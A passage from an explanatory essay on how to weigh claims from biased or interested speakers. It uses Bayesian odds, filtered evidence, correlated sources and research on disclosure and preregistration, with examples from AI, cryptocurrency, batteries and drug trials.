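| I am right, so she must be wrong, and she is too clever and well informed to have made an ordinary mistake | That the debunker's own view is correct | Would allow people to dismiss anyone who disagreed, including those who know more |
| She has seen conclusive evidence and still rejects it | That the evidence permits only one reasonable answer | Fits the Flat Earth Society, but few serious disputes |
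| Something about her tends to bias people | That it does tend to bias people, that it applies to her, and that nothing offsets it | People are poor judges of all three |
| One of us is biased, and it is not me | That the debunker is unbiased, and that bias explains the disagreement | People can't reliably tell whether they are biased |

Ballantyne takes an example of the third kind from the philosopher David Christensen. At a school music contest, a listener is convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks the opposite, and turns out to be Aksel's father. The listener can reasonably give the father's opinion less weight, because parents tend to overrate their children. But if the father is also a professional contest judge, trained to avoid favouritism, the listener no longer has good reason to think him biased.

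Few people look for facts that would offset a speaker's apparent bias. Ballantyne cites research showing that people sometimes expect others to be more biased than they are, and that they explain other people's behaviour by character when the situation explains it better. When someone disagrees with them, they tend to look for what might have biased that person and overlook what might have helped that person see the truth. A critic who learns that an engineer works for an AI company will think of her salary before he thinks of what she has learned about the models. He may also have a stake of his own, in which case the same reasoning would count against his opinion.

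The fourth approach fails for a different reason. Ballantyne compares the debunker to a pilot at high altitude who knows that lack of oxygen impairs judgment but doesn't feel impaired. Her fuel calculations would seem correct to her whether or not she was impaired, so she needs an oxygen detector. In one early experiment, scientists in a low-pressure chamber turned blue and could hardly stand, yet when onlookers let the air back in, one of the subjects wrote an indignant note about whoever had "turned tap". Someone who checks his own mind for bias and finds none is in a similar position. Psychologists are also rather pessimistic that people can correct their own biases, even with training.

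Ballantyne concludes that people can dismiss dissenters as biased much less often than they would like, so disagreement should lower their confidence more often than it does. Philosophers dispute whether disagreement with an equally able and well-informed person always gives a reason to be less confident. Ballantyne's argument matters to both sides because both had accepted the other person's bias as a reason to stay confident. His conclusion applies less clearly to public arguments over technology, because people often have no idea whether an opponent is as well informed as they are, and failing to show that she is biased does not settle whether she is competent.

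### The bias blind spot

Ballantyne relies on research into the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. Psychologists have offered several explanations. People judge others by their behaviour but themselves by their thoughts, where they don't notice bias. They also assume that they see the world as it is, so they conclude that an informed person who disagrees must be biased. In one experiment, students who disagreed with the US president's decision to invade Iraq thought he was more self-interested than students who agreed with it did. People also like to think well of themselves, and in one survey 94 per cent of college teachers rated their own work above average.

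David Mandel, Collins and colleagues tested some of the explanations for the bias blind spot in two experiments with 1,057 people and 18 biases (*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, 2022). Participants read a description of a bias, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they and the average respondent showed it. In the first experiment, they rated themselves 4.20 on average and the average respondent 4.73. In the second, they gave ratings of 4.36 and 4.84. A group's average bias can't be lower than that of its average member, so some of the ratings must be wrong.

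Mandel and colleagues found limited evidence that people with larger blind spots really are less biased. Participants who did better on reasoning tests had slightly larger blind spots, but those with a larger blind spot for a particular bias generally did not show less of that bias. The study also found little support for the theory that people look inward to judge themselves. Participants said they relied more on how people generally behave, even when rating themselves, and differences in strategy accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in the blind spot.

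The most successful explanation was that the effect comes largely from the wording of the experiments. Participants may have rated the average respondent as biased because they had just read that people show a certain bias. As this predicts, ratings of others varied less than self-ratings, and more of them were above the middle of the scale (74 per cent against 50 in the first experiment). However, the experiments did not vary the wording, and a real blind spot would also produce higher ratings for others. An older result, that people generally rated a parent as no more biased than themselves, is harder to explain away. People may see less bias in anyone they know well, and a critic of a technology seldom knows its advocates well.

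If the wording does explain much of the blind spot, Ballantyne's case becomes weaker, but his comparison with the pilot still holds because it requires only that people can't detect their own biases by introspection. Thomas Kelly, in *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, argues that introspection about bias is necessarily unreliable, not just because of how human minds happen to work. He also argues that a person's social environment can make her biased even if her own thinking works perfectly. Someone who reasons flawlessly from a feed full of other bitcoin holders' posts would find nothing wrong by examining her reasoning.

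### Biases that are well documented and one-sided

The strongest reply to Ballantyne is that some charges of bias do not depend on intuitions about other people. Researchers have compared thousands of drug trials and found that company-sponsored trials favoured the product more often than the others did. A reader who discounts a company's summary of its own drug knows that such summaries tend to be favourable and can see who paid for this one. The reader can also check for safeguards, such as an analysis by outsiders, without first deciding whether the drug works or whether he is unbiased.

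Ballantyne largely accepts this. He counts Aksel's father and climate scientists funded by the oil industry as easy cases, and says his argument concerns harder ones. The disagreement is therefore about how many disputes are easy. In the disputes over e-cigarettes and sugary drinks, the evidence of industry bias is strong enough to justify heavily discounting the industry's testimony.

A general pattern of bias does not show that a particular study is wrong. Better experiments on phone radiation, for example, shifted the evidence towards the industry's position. Bias can also look one-sided when researchers examine only one side, and they have mostly not studied advocates' funding. In the disputes over cryptocurrency and AI, both sides have money, reputations or loyalties at stake, so dismissing everyone with a stake would leave few people to listen to.

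### Is it reasonable to infer bias from disagreement alone?

In *Bias* (2022), Kelly partly defends an inference that Ballantyne rejects, that a person is biased because she is wrong. He defines bias, when the word is used as a criticism, as a systematic departure from a genuine norm. Which norm applies can depend on a person's role. A review of the book in Public Discourse (2023) contrasts a mother at a swimming pool, who would seem callous if she cared no more about her own child's safety than about anyone else's, with a lifeguard, whose job is to be impartial. Similarly, a company's lawyer breaks no rule by presenting only the company's case, but a member of a safety panel who did the same would be biased.

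Accuracy is one of the norms in Kelly's account of bias. If a woman is convinced, on good evidence, that bitcoin is worthless, a newsletter that publishes a new reason to buy it every week must seem to her to depart from the truth in one direction. She should therefore think it biased, even if she knows nothing about who writes it. Kelly holds that people are often rationally required to draw such conclusions about those who disagree with them. This may be why charges of bias in disputes over AI and cryptocurrency seem obvious to the people who make them.

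The newsletter's writer can reason the same way about her. Kelly replies that if one of them is in fact unbiased, their positions differ, because that person will generally be better placed to stand firm. He suspects that "the rich get richer": people with accurate views judge sources well and so become more accurate, while people with biased views trust the wrong sources and get worse.

A critical review of *Bias* objects that being right is different from being reasonable. It imagines a man with an inborn sense of direction who, blindfolded and spun around, always points north. Without evidence that he has this ability, he is no more reasonable than a lucky guesser. The review also argues that people can be consistently wrong without being biased. People who believed that the sun went round the earth were following the evidence they had, and the bitcoin newsletter could be wrong every week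 for the same reason. In *In Defense of Bias* (2025), a set of replies to other critics, Kelly acknowledges that the credibility of some of his claims depends on further empirical research.

Even if Kelly is right, a charge of bias based only on disagreement does little to settle that disagreement. If the woman thinks the newsletter is biased only because she thinks bitcoin is worthless, she can't cite that bias as a reason to ignore what it says about bitcoin's value. Christensen argues that she needs an independent reason that does not rely on the reasoning behind her own view. Learning that a cryptocurrency exchange pays for the newsletter would give her such a reason, because she could learn this without assuming anything about what bitcoin is worth.

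## How much should you discount a claim from an interested speaker?

A reader who learns that a cryptocurrency exchange funds a newsletter has a reason to trust the newsletter less. To decide how much less, the reader needs to estimate how likely the newsletter would be to publish a given claim if it were true, and how likely if it were false. Both estimates will be rough, and so will the resulting discount, but they can still prevent some large mistakes.

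### The odds rule

Odds express a probability as a ratio. A claim with a 30 per cent chance of being true has a 70 per cent chance of being false, so its odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. When new evidence arrives,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

Suppose a company says its new home battery will last 15 years, and a buyer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that this is true. The table gives the probability the buyer should assign to the claim after hearing any one of three people endorse it.

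| Speaker | Chance of endorsing if true | Chance of endorsing if false | Likelihood ratio | Buyer's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent analyst | 80% | 20% | 4 | 63% |
| Shareholder in the company | 95% | 75% | 1.27 | 35% |
| Maker of a rival battery | 30% | 3% | 10 | 81% |

For the analyst, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the new odds are 0.43 × 4, or about 1.71, which is a probability of 1.71/2.71, or 63 per cent. The shareholder is the most likely of the three to endorse a battery that lasts, but his endorsement is the weakest evidence because he would probably have endorsed a bad battery too. It makes no difference to the buyer whether he is lying or believes what he says.

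When a speaker is easy to predict, you can quickly work out a limit on the new probability, which can't be higher than the old one divided by the overall chance that the speaker would make the claim. The buyer thinks there is an 81 per cent chance that the shareholder will endorse the battery (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.75), so after the endorsement her estimate of 30 per cent can't rise above 37 per cent (30/0.81). Someone who thought a rise in bitcoin's price 30 per cent likely, and was 99 per cent sure that Michael Saylor would forecast one, should not go above 30.3 per cent after hearing him.

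The shortcut also works with published figures. About 92 per cent of laboratory studies of e-cigarettes by authors with ties to tobacco companies found no potential harm. If a reader expects the next such study to follow the pattern, a finding of no harm can raise her probability that the product is harmless by a factor of at most 1/0.92, or about 1.09.

### Worthless praise is not bad news

If the shareholder is 95 per cent likely to endorse a battery whether it is good or bad, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the buyer should stay at 30 per cent rather than go lower. In 1963 Mandy Rice-Davies, a witness in a British political scandal, said of a peer's denial, "He would, wouldn't he?" That was a good reason to give the denial no weight, but not to treat it as a confession.

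When a speaker nearly always praises, their silence is more informative than their praise. With the figures in the table, the shareholder fails to endorse a good battery 5 per cent of the time and a bad one 25 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.2, which lowers the buyer's estimated chance that the battery is good from 30 per cent to 8. Silence from the analyst would lower it only to 10 per cent.

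Weak evidence for a claim can also count against it, if the speaker would have offered stronger evidence had there been any. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins tested this in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021), using a game that 723 people completed. Five sticks, hidden from a judge, were each between 1 and 9 inches long, and the judge had to decide whether their average length was more or less than 5 inches. One contestant gained if the judge said "longer", and the other if the judge said "shorter". Both contestants could see all the sticks, but each could show the judge only one.

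Suppose the "longer" contestant shows a 6-inch stick. If he picked it at random, and all lengths are equally likely, the other four should average 5 inches and the whole set 5.2. If he picked the longest, the other four lie between 1 and 6 inches and should average 3.5, so the whole set should average

(6 + 4 × 3.5) / 5 = 4 inches

A stick that is longer than the midpoint has become evidence that the average is below it.

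Participants first said which stick they thought a contestant would show, and then played the judge. Two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these participants saw weak evidence for one side, their average judgement moved towards the other side, to 35 on a scale where 50 meant undecided. The remaining third did not expect the strongest stick, and their average was 50. On average, then, weak evidence counted against a side only among participants who expected to see its best evidence. A listener should count a weak argument against a speaker's side only if the speaker knows the evidence and has had a fair chance to present it. A shareholder who praises a battery's colour in a brief interview may not have been asked how long it lasts.

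### Statements against interest

A statement against interest is a claim that would hurt the speaker if people believed it. The rival manufacturer in the table loses sales if buyers think the new battery lasts 15 years. It would rarely say so if it were true, but it would almost never say so if it were false. The ratio is as high as 10 because that second probability is so low.

The second figure is also easy to get wrong. Suppose the rival has secretly bought a licence to make the same battery, and would endorse a bad one 20 per cent of the time instead of 3. The ratio drops to 1.5, and the buyer's confidence should be 39 per cent, not 81. It is worth checking that a speaker really loses by a statement against interest before relying on it. Elon Musk's warnings about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models fail this check because he sells a competing model. Jacob Coxon's warning about Anthropic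 does better, since he left the company before he would have received any shares in it, though he kept his shares in OpenAI.

Newspaper endorsements give some evidence that people find surprising statements more persuasive. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that voters were more likely to support a presidential candidate after a newspaper endorsed him, but the effect depended on the newspaper's politics. Endorsements of Democrats had less effect when they came from left-leaning papers than from neutral or right-leaning ones, and the reverse held for Republicans. According to Nieman Lab, Knight and Chiang put the chance that the *New York Times* would endorse George W. Bush in 2000 at 10 per cent. Its endorsement of Al Gore had minimal impact. The *Dallas Morning News* endorsed Bush, as expected, and persuaded less than 1 per cent of its readers to switch, according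 to *Endorsements matter but voters are wise to media bias* (2011). The *Denver Post*'s endorsement of Gore and the *Chicago Sun-Times*'s endorsement of Bush, which Knight and Chiang had thought 35 and 42 per cent likely respectively, each persuaded about 3 per cent of readers to switch.

The shortcut gives a similar ranking. If a voter initially thinks the two candidates are equally likely to be the better one, an endorsement that was 90 per cent predictable can justify at most 50/0.9, or 56 per cent, confidence in the endorsed candidate. An endorsement that had a 35 per cent chance of being made has no such limit. But the findings show only that readers discount in the right direction, and can't show whether 3 per cent was the right number of people to persuade.

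### Forecasts with numbers in them

Many claims about a technology are figures, such as a price or a growth rate. A listener can think of such a figure as

report = truth + bias + noise

Bias is the push from the speaker's stake, commitment or group. Noise is ordinary error, which is as likely to make the figure too low as too high. The listener's best estimate is then

estimate = *m* + *w* × (*r* − *b* − *m*)

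*w* = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance + bias variance)

Here *m* is what the listener expected before hearing the report, *r* is the report, and *b* is the bias the listener expects. The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. A variance is the square of a standard deviation, which measures how far a quantity typically falls from its average. The prior variance reflects how unsure the listener was about *m*, and the bias variance reflects how unsure the listener is about *b*.

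Suppose an investor thinks 5 per cent is a reasonable return to expect from cryptocurrency over the next year, and then hears an owner forecast 22 per cent, the average among American owners in 2021. Non-owners expected 15 points less than that. If the investor blames half of the gap on owning and half on whatever led the owners to buy, *b* is 7.5. If all three standard deviations are 10 points,

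*w* = 100 / (100 + 100 + 100) = 1/3

estimate = 5 + 1/3 × (22 − 7.5 − 5) ≈ 8.2 per cent

Most of the drop from 22 to 8.2 is unrelated to the owner's stake. Even if the investor were certain that the owner had no bias, *w* would be 1/2 and the estimate 13.5, because one noisy forecast should never completely replace his earlier estimate. Being unsure about the bias, while expecting none on average, lowers the estimate to 10.7. Subtracting *b* lowers it by the last 2.5 points. Setting *b* 6 points too high would make the estimate only 2 points too low.

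Under the same assumptions, he would do worse by believing such reports outright than by ignoring them, and somewhat better by using the formula than by ignoring them. He would typically miss the truth by 16 points if he believed them (the square root of 100 + 100 + 7.5²), by 10 if he ignored them and kept to his own view, and by 8.2 if he used the formula.

The same formula works for a critic's forecast, with a negative *b*. If a critic predicts a 20 per cent loss and the investor expects that forecast to be 7.5 points too low, the estimate is 5 + 1/3 × (−20 + 7.5 − 5), or about −0.8 per cent.

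The formula assumes that the bias is about the same size whatever the truth is and that very large errors are rare, so it suits survey answers better than slogans. A speaker who says that bitcoin will reach $7 million may well have said so regardless of what he knew, and the sensible weight *w* for his claim is close to zero.

### Estimating the bias from past forecasts

The best source for estimating *b* is the speaker's own record. Suppose a battery trade association has forecast sales growth in each of five years, and its forecasts were too high by 12, 5, 18, 5 and 20 percentage points. The average error is 12, so *b* is 12. The noise, measured by the standard deviation of the errors, is about 7. With only five forecasts, the estimate of *b* is uncertain by about 7/√5, or 3 points.

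This year the association forecasts 33 per cent, and an investor who had expected 15, give or take 10, works out

*w* = 100 / (100 + 49.5 + 9.9) ≈ 0.63

estimate = 15 + 0.63 × (33 − 12 − 15) ≈ 18.8 per cent

The association has a larger bias than the cryptocurrency owner, but its forecast gets almost twice the weight because that bias is very steady. A reader who knows the size of a steady bias can correct for it.

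A speaker's forecasting record can mislead if it includes only the memorable forecasts rather than every one that has come due. Good or bad luck for the whole technology will also look like a trait of the speaker. AI company leaders, for example, might look much less accurate after a slowdown. Comparing speakers with disinterested forecasters on the same questions removes some of this luck, but any difference in accuracy still reflects the speakers' inside knowledge, which is a reason to trust them more.

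A good record on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Someone who forecasts test scores accurately may still be badly biased about whether his product is safe. A speaker who notices that listeners subtract 12 points from his forecasts can add another 12, so recent forecasts are a better guide to his current bias than old ones.

Many speakers have no track record. For them, the listener has to start with an estimate based on people in a similar position and revise it as the speaker's own forecasts prove right or wrong. A reader of drug trials, for example, can start from the finding that sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to report success.

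### Three studies out of three, or three out of twenty

Instead of giving an opinion, a speaker can present true evidence but choose which evidence to show, like the food additive's manufacturer. The odds rule shows how much difference that choice makes.

Suppose a study of a good technology has a 70 per cent chance of favouring it, and a study of a bad one has a 50 per cent chance. If a company ran three studies and all three were favourable, the likelihood ratio is

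(0.7 / 0.5)³ ≈ 2.7

which takes a reader from 30 per cent to 54. But if the company ran more than three and always shows three favourable ones when it has them, the reader has learned only that it had at least three to show.

| Studies the company ran | Chance of at least three favourable, good technology | Chance of at least three favourable, bad technology | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability |
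|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 12.5% | 2.7 | 54% |
| 5 | 84% | 50% | 1.7 | 42% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 94.5% | 1.06 | 31% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 99.98% | 1.00 | 30% |

Three favourable studies picked from twenty are worthless praise, however good each of them is.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates the general point with a coin that is equally likely to be biased two-thirds towards heads or two-thirds towards tails. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky argues that the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report. The table gives this probability for three ways of choosing.

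| How the speaker chose | What the listener learns | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Would have reported flips 4, 6 and 9 however they landed | Three heads out of three | 89% |
| Reports three heads whenever there are three to report | At least three heads out of ten | 59% |
| Reports every head | Three heads and seven tails | 6% |

The listener hears the same true sentence in every row, but how much she should update on it depends on how the speaker chooses what to say.

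The last row also explains why the end of a speech can matter more than any single point in it. In a comment under his essay, Yudkowsky described listening to a clever advocate hired to argue one side. The listener's confidence should rise with each good point, then fall sharply when the advocate stops, because she then knows that he has no more. If a reader knew that the company in the example above had run twenty studies and published every favourable one, seeing only three would be strong evidence against its claim. The likelihood ratio would be 0.7³ × 0.3¹⁷ divided by 0.5²⁰, or about 1 in 2,150.

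### Why a sceptical buyer can make a seller honest

The economist Paul Milgrom studied how sellers behave when they know that buyers think like this. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. He can hide any of them but can't lie about them, perhaps because the law forbids it or the buyer can check. Milgrom proved that if the buyer can tell when something is missing, and disclosure costs nothing, the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters.

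Suppose batteries have quality scores from 1 to 10, all equally common, and each seller knows his own score. If nobody disclosed their scores, buyers would assume the average, 5.5, so every seller with a 6 or more would gain by showing his. Buyers would then realise that the silent sellers have scores from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would disclose too. Sellers with a 3 and then those with a 2 would follow for the same reason, and buyers could infer that any seller who stayed silent had a 1.

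Milgrom's own proof is shorter. A salesman never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full truth would, so the buyer's opinion is never too low. But a buyer who understands the salesman's habits is right on average. His opinion can therefore never be too high either, because there are no underestimates to balance the overestimates.

He also considered a buyer with time for only a few pieces of data. The salesman can show his best ones, so the buyer should assume that any piece left out is no better than the worst one shown. The same reasoning applies to a leaflet with room for three studies.

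The weak spot is the assumption that the buyer can tell when something is missing. Milgrom pointed out that a salesman's "I have reported everything I know" is hard to check, and left that case for others. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose tests sometimes give no clear result. He announces a good result and keeps quiet about a bad one, and buyers can't distinguish his silence from that of a seller whose test was inconclusive. Suppose a product has a 30 per cent chance of being good and half of all tests are inconclusive. Silence then leaves a chance of

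(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 18 per cent

An interested speaker's silence about results is a reason to suspect they are unfavorable, but it is far from proof. A start-up with one new product may not have any results yet, though a large drug company usually does.

Real buyers are also less suspicious than the buyers in Milgrom's model. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts when sellers expect buyers not to be suspicious. This mostly worked, because many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback on how they were doing. Members of the public rarely get such feedback about a new technology.

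### Ten speakers with one stake

If a conference has ten enthusiastic speakers instead of one, and they are independent of each other, the listener can multiply their likelihood ratios. Ten such speakers, each with a ratio of 4, would give a combined ratio of about a million.

Ten shareholders in the battery company each have a ratio of 1.27, and a buyer who multiplied those would get

1.27¹⁰ ≈ 10.6

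which takes her from 30 per cent to 82. That is more than the rival's statement against interest achieved. It is also absurd, because one thing, the value of their shares, makes all ten of them likely to praise the battery whether or not it lasts. If the stake affects them so strongly that all ten would speak up whenever one would, their combined ratio is still 1.27, and the buyer should be at 35 per cent.

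Averaging ten cryptocurrency owners' forecasts removes most of the noise, because their random errors tend to cancel, but does not reduce a bias they share. If the ten forecasts average 22 per cent, the noise variance falls from 100 to 10 and the bias variance stays at 100, so the weight *w* rises from 0.33 to 0.48 and the investor's estimate from 8.2 to 9.5 per cent. Even a million owners could not raise the estimate above 9.75 per cent. If the ten had unrelated biases, their average would raise the estimate to 12.9 per cent.

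In general, if the errors of *n* speakers have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, the speakers are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. In the example *ρ* is 0.5, because half of each owner's error variance is shared, and ten owners are worth 1.8. With a correlation of 0.9 they would be worth 1.1. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that limits of this kind tend to be remarkably low. It follows that an investor does better to look for a different kind of speaker than for more of the same. One owner and one critic, each with a standard deviation of 10 for noise and for bias, would cut his typical error from 10 points to 7.1 if their biases are unrelated. Ten owners would cut it to 7.2.

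People are bad at judging how much to discount a claim, even when nobody has a motive to mislead them. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) describes an experiment in which participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, produced equally reliable estimates. One group saw all four. The other saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. In one round the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best estimate was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which contain the same information. The simple average of those numbers is about 9.9, which is too high because all four include A's estimate.

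Enke and Zimmermann measured how far people ignored repetition, on a scale from 0 (allowing for it fully) to 1 (ignoring it). The median in the second group was 0.68, and raising the stakes hardly changed it. When there were only two numbers to combine, the median was 0. Most participants could do the sums but did not notice that they needed to. An ordinary news feed has no diagram showing who got the story from whom.

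### How well people discount without doing the sums

People do much better when the motive is in plain sight. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, proposed a mathematical model of how a listener should treat an adviser who may be self-interested. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) tests such a model, in which advisers act as if they want to maximise

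*λ* × listener's gain + (1 − *λ*) × adviser's gain

with *λ* running from 0 for a completely selfish adviser to 1 for a completely unselfish one. The 626 American participants in the first experiment imagined, for example, that a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner had recommended a credit card and would earn a referral bonus of nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants trusted the advice less as the bonus rose, and the bonus did less damage when they thought the adviser cared about them. Across the 16 combinations, the average answers matched the model's predictions very closely, with correlations of at least 0.94 for credit cards, houses and medicines.

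The model matches people's answers partly because the researchers fitted three of its settings to them, and people may be less careful with a real friend than with an imaginary one. A second experiment tested a less obvious prediction. When the adviser and the listener stood to gain together, a bigger incentive made people trust the advice more, as it should. A stake is a reason for suspicion only to the extent that the speaker can win while the listener loses. Passengers are right to be glad that an airline pilot has an enormous stake in the aeroplane's safety.

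Incentives can also affect how carefully a speaker has looked, and people seem to understand this much less well. *Attention and Social Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which incentives changed how accurate people were, but few other participants could consistently tell even which incentives made people more accurate. An unbiased pundit's claims may still deserve little weight if he loses nothing by being wrong, because he has had no reason to check them.

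### Discounting too much

Listeners can also discount too much. In experiments, people often underuse good advice, a tendency psychologists call egocentric discounting. *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* tested whether people hold back because they suspect dishonesty, using an online task where one player could see another's advice or answers. A competitive incentive led to more dishonest advice and reduced players' influence on each other, so some of the caution was justified.

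Readers can discount a claim too much by counting the same bias twice. A reader might subtract 7.5 points from the owner's forecast, then another 7.5 on learning that the owner also runs a cryptocurrency website, even though the first figure already came from comparing owners with everyone else. Readers can also go too far by dismissing real evidence because an interested person produced it. The experiments on phone radiation showed that sponsored studies can still provide such evidence.

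Yudkowsky warned against using a speaker's selection of evidence as an excuse to ignore any argument one dislikes. Someone annoyed by an argument against his side has usually followed the dispute for a while and already knows his side's best points. He therefore has no reason to think the speaker is hiding favourable evidence he hasn't heard, so he should still give the argument weight. Selection is a much bigger worry for a newcomer who has heard only one side. She should assume the other side has something to say, and find out what it is before she changes her mind much.

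The most damaging error is to discount speakers on only one side. Suppose two people each think a claim about nuclear power is 50 per cent likely to be true. They hear an advocate and a critic, both biased, whose arguments deserve likelihood ratios of 2 and 1/2. Someone who weighs both arguments stays at 50 per cent. If the first listener dismisses the critic as a paid campaigner, she moves to 67 per cent, and if the second dismisses the advocate as an industry mouthpiece, he moves to 33. After five such pairs of speakers, they are at 97 and 3 per cent, even though they heard the same arguments and every speaker they dismissed was biased.

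## Which safeguards reduce bias, and which backfire?

Readers are inconsistent in how much they discount claims from people with a stake in the outcome, so institutions also try to keep bias out of the claims, or at least make it easier to see. Their most common safeguard is disclosure, telling the audience about the speaker's stake. In some experiments, disclosure has made speakers' advice worse.

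### Disclosure

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to guess the value of the coins in six jars, which held $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The 80 estimators saw each jar from a few feet away for about ten seconds, and earned more for accurate guesses. The 67 advisers could examine the jars closely, and each wrote a suggested value for an estimator. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. For about half of the advisers with this conflict of interest, the advice form disclosed the conflict to the estimator in large bold type.

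| What earned the adviser more | Did the estimator know? | Average advice | Average estimate | Estimator's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | Yes | $16.48 | $14.21 | $1.64 |
| A high estimate | No | $20.16 | $16.81 | $1.59 |
| A high estimate | Yes | $24.16 | $18.14 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved further from the advice, but only by about $2.50 more than those who did not know. Their average estimate was almost exactly right, but only because the inflated advice happened to offset the students' tendency to undervalue the jars. Individual estimates were more scattered, and the average miss rose from $5.14 to $6.69.

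Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers may have exaggerated more after disclosure because they expected estimators to discount their advice. Others may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who knew about their conflict of interest. In a second experiment, 261 people advised on or estimated the sale prices of real houses. Advisers with a conflict suggested $236,137 on average without disclosure and $255,394 with it, while those without a conflict suggested about $204,000.

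Listeners may correct too little for a speaker's bias because it is hard to ignore a number after hearing it. Cain and a colleague asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer 50 per cent too high or too low. They warned some students that the suggestions came from someone trying to push their answers up, or down. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no detectable difference.

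Later work supports the finding about advisers better than the finding about listeners. Sunita Sah repeated a later experiment by the same team in 2019, according to FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a database of replications. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict, but Sah found little or no sign that disclosure made listeners less accurate. But in Ismayilov and Potters's experiment, reported in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (2013), deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure.

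Other researchers found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation, when clients could punish bad advice, or when advisers had been reminded to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In one, advisers knew a narrow range containing the true value, and many still gave advice outside it, so feedback after each round exposed them. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but anyone can check the objection against the experiments' designs. The objection seems especially strong for contested technologies, where a forecast such as bitcoin's price in 2045 can't yet be checked. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* also found that concern for reputation curbed self-serving advice only when there was no disclosure.

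Disclosure may work best by discouraging people from acquiring conflicts of interest. Medical Xpress (2014) describes three experiments, the first with 97 pairs of advisers and clients, and reports the conclusion that disclosure can succeed if it leads professionals to avoid conflicts so that they can truthfully declare none.

### Do experts make good use of disclosures?

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of made-up trials of three invented drugs. The summaries varied in how rigorous the trial was and whether they listed a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health or no funder. The 269 doctors who replied could tell rigorous trials from weak ones, and were more willing to prescribe a drug after a rigorous trial. But they also marked down company-funded trials by about the same amount at every level of rigour. Their odds of being willing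 to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the government had.

It is reasonable to give sponsored trials somewhat less weight, because they favour the product more often than other trials do, even when they pass the standard checks. But a sponsor has less room to influence a large, well-blinded trial than a small, loose one, so this reduction in weight should probably be smaller for more rigorous trials. A company that expects the same suspicion however rigorous its trial is also has less reason to pay for a rigorous one.

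Telling journal reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest did not change their recommendations in a randomized trial, according to the magazine Lab Manager. It is unclear whether that was a mistake. Most reviewers strongly believed that they could correct for a conflict, but Carnegie Mellon University reports that even experienced reviewers usually could not describe a specific, effective way to do so. Journals did not tell them whether to reject a paper with a conflict, check its methods more closely or do something else.

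### Choosing the method before seeing the result

In preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses, outcomes and planned analysis before they collect or examine the data. This limits the kind of choices that made the imaginary nicotine inhaler look better than a patch. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, after researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Registration may not explain the whole fall, because it was not assigned at random and better existing treatments may have made it harder for new ones to show a benefit.

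Anne Scheel and colleagues found a similar gap in psychology. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of ordinary papers, but in only 44 per cent of registered reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt, but that seems unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

Registering a trial's plan helps only if somebody compares the plan with the published paper. For example, in the Juul-sponsored trials, researchers reported or properly declared fewer than half of their planned outcomes. Registration also can't correct a bad plan, such as one that compares a product with a low-strength nicotine patch.

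Blind analysis hides the result from researchers while they decide how to analyze their data. Physicists at Fermilab used it to measure the magnetism of the muon, a particle like a heavy electron. Two people outside the team set the frequency of a clock used in the experiment and kept the exact number secret. The team needed that number to calculate its final result, and it did not open the envelope containing it until 2021, after settling its methods. The researchers therefore could not stop looking for errors just because the result had come out as they hoped.

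Little direct evidence shows how much bias blind analysis removes, because few researchers have analysed the same data both blind and unblinded. The best support comes from the experiments on timing, where advisers who judged two investments before learning about a commission deceived themselves less than those who learned about it first. Blinding is also difficult when researchers can guess what the data are about, or when only one side would welcome an unexpected result.

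### Several teams with the same data

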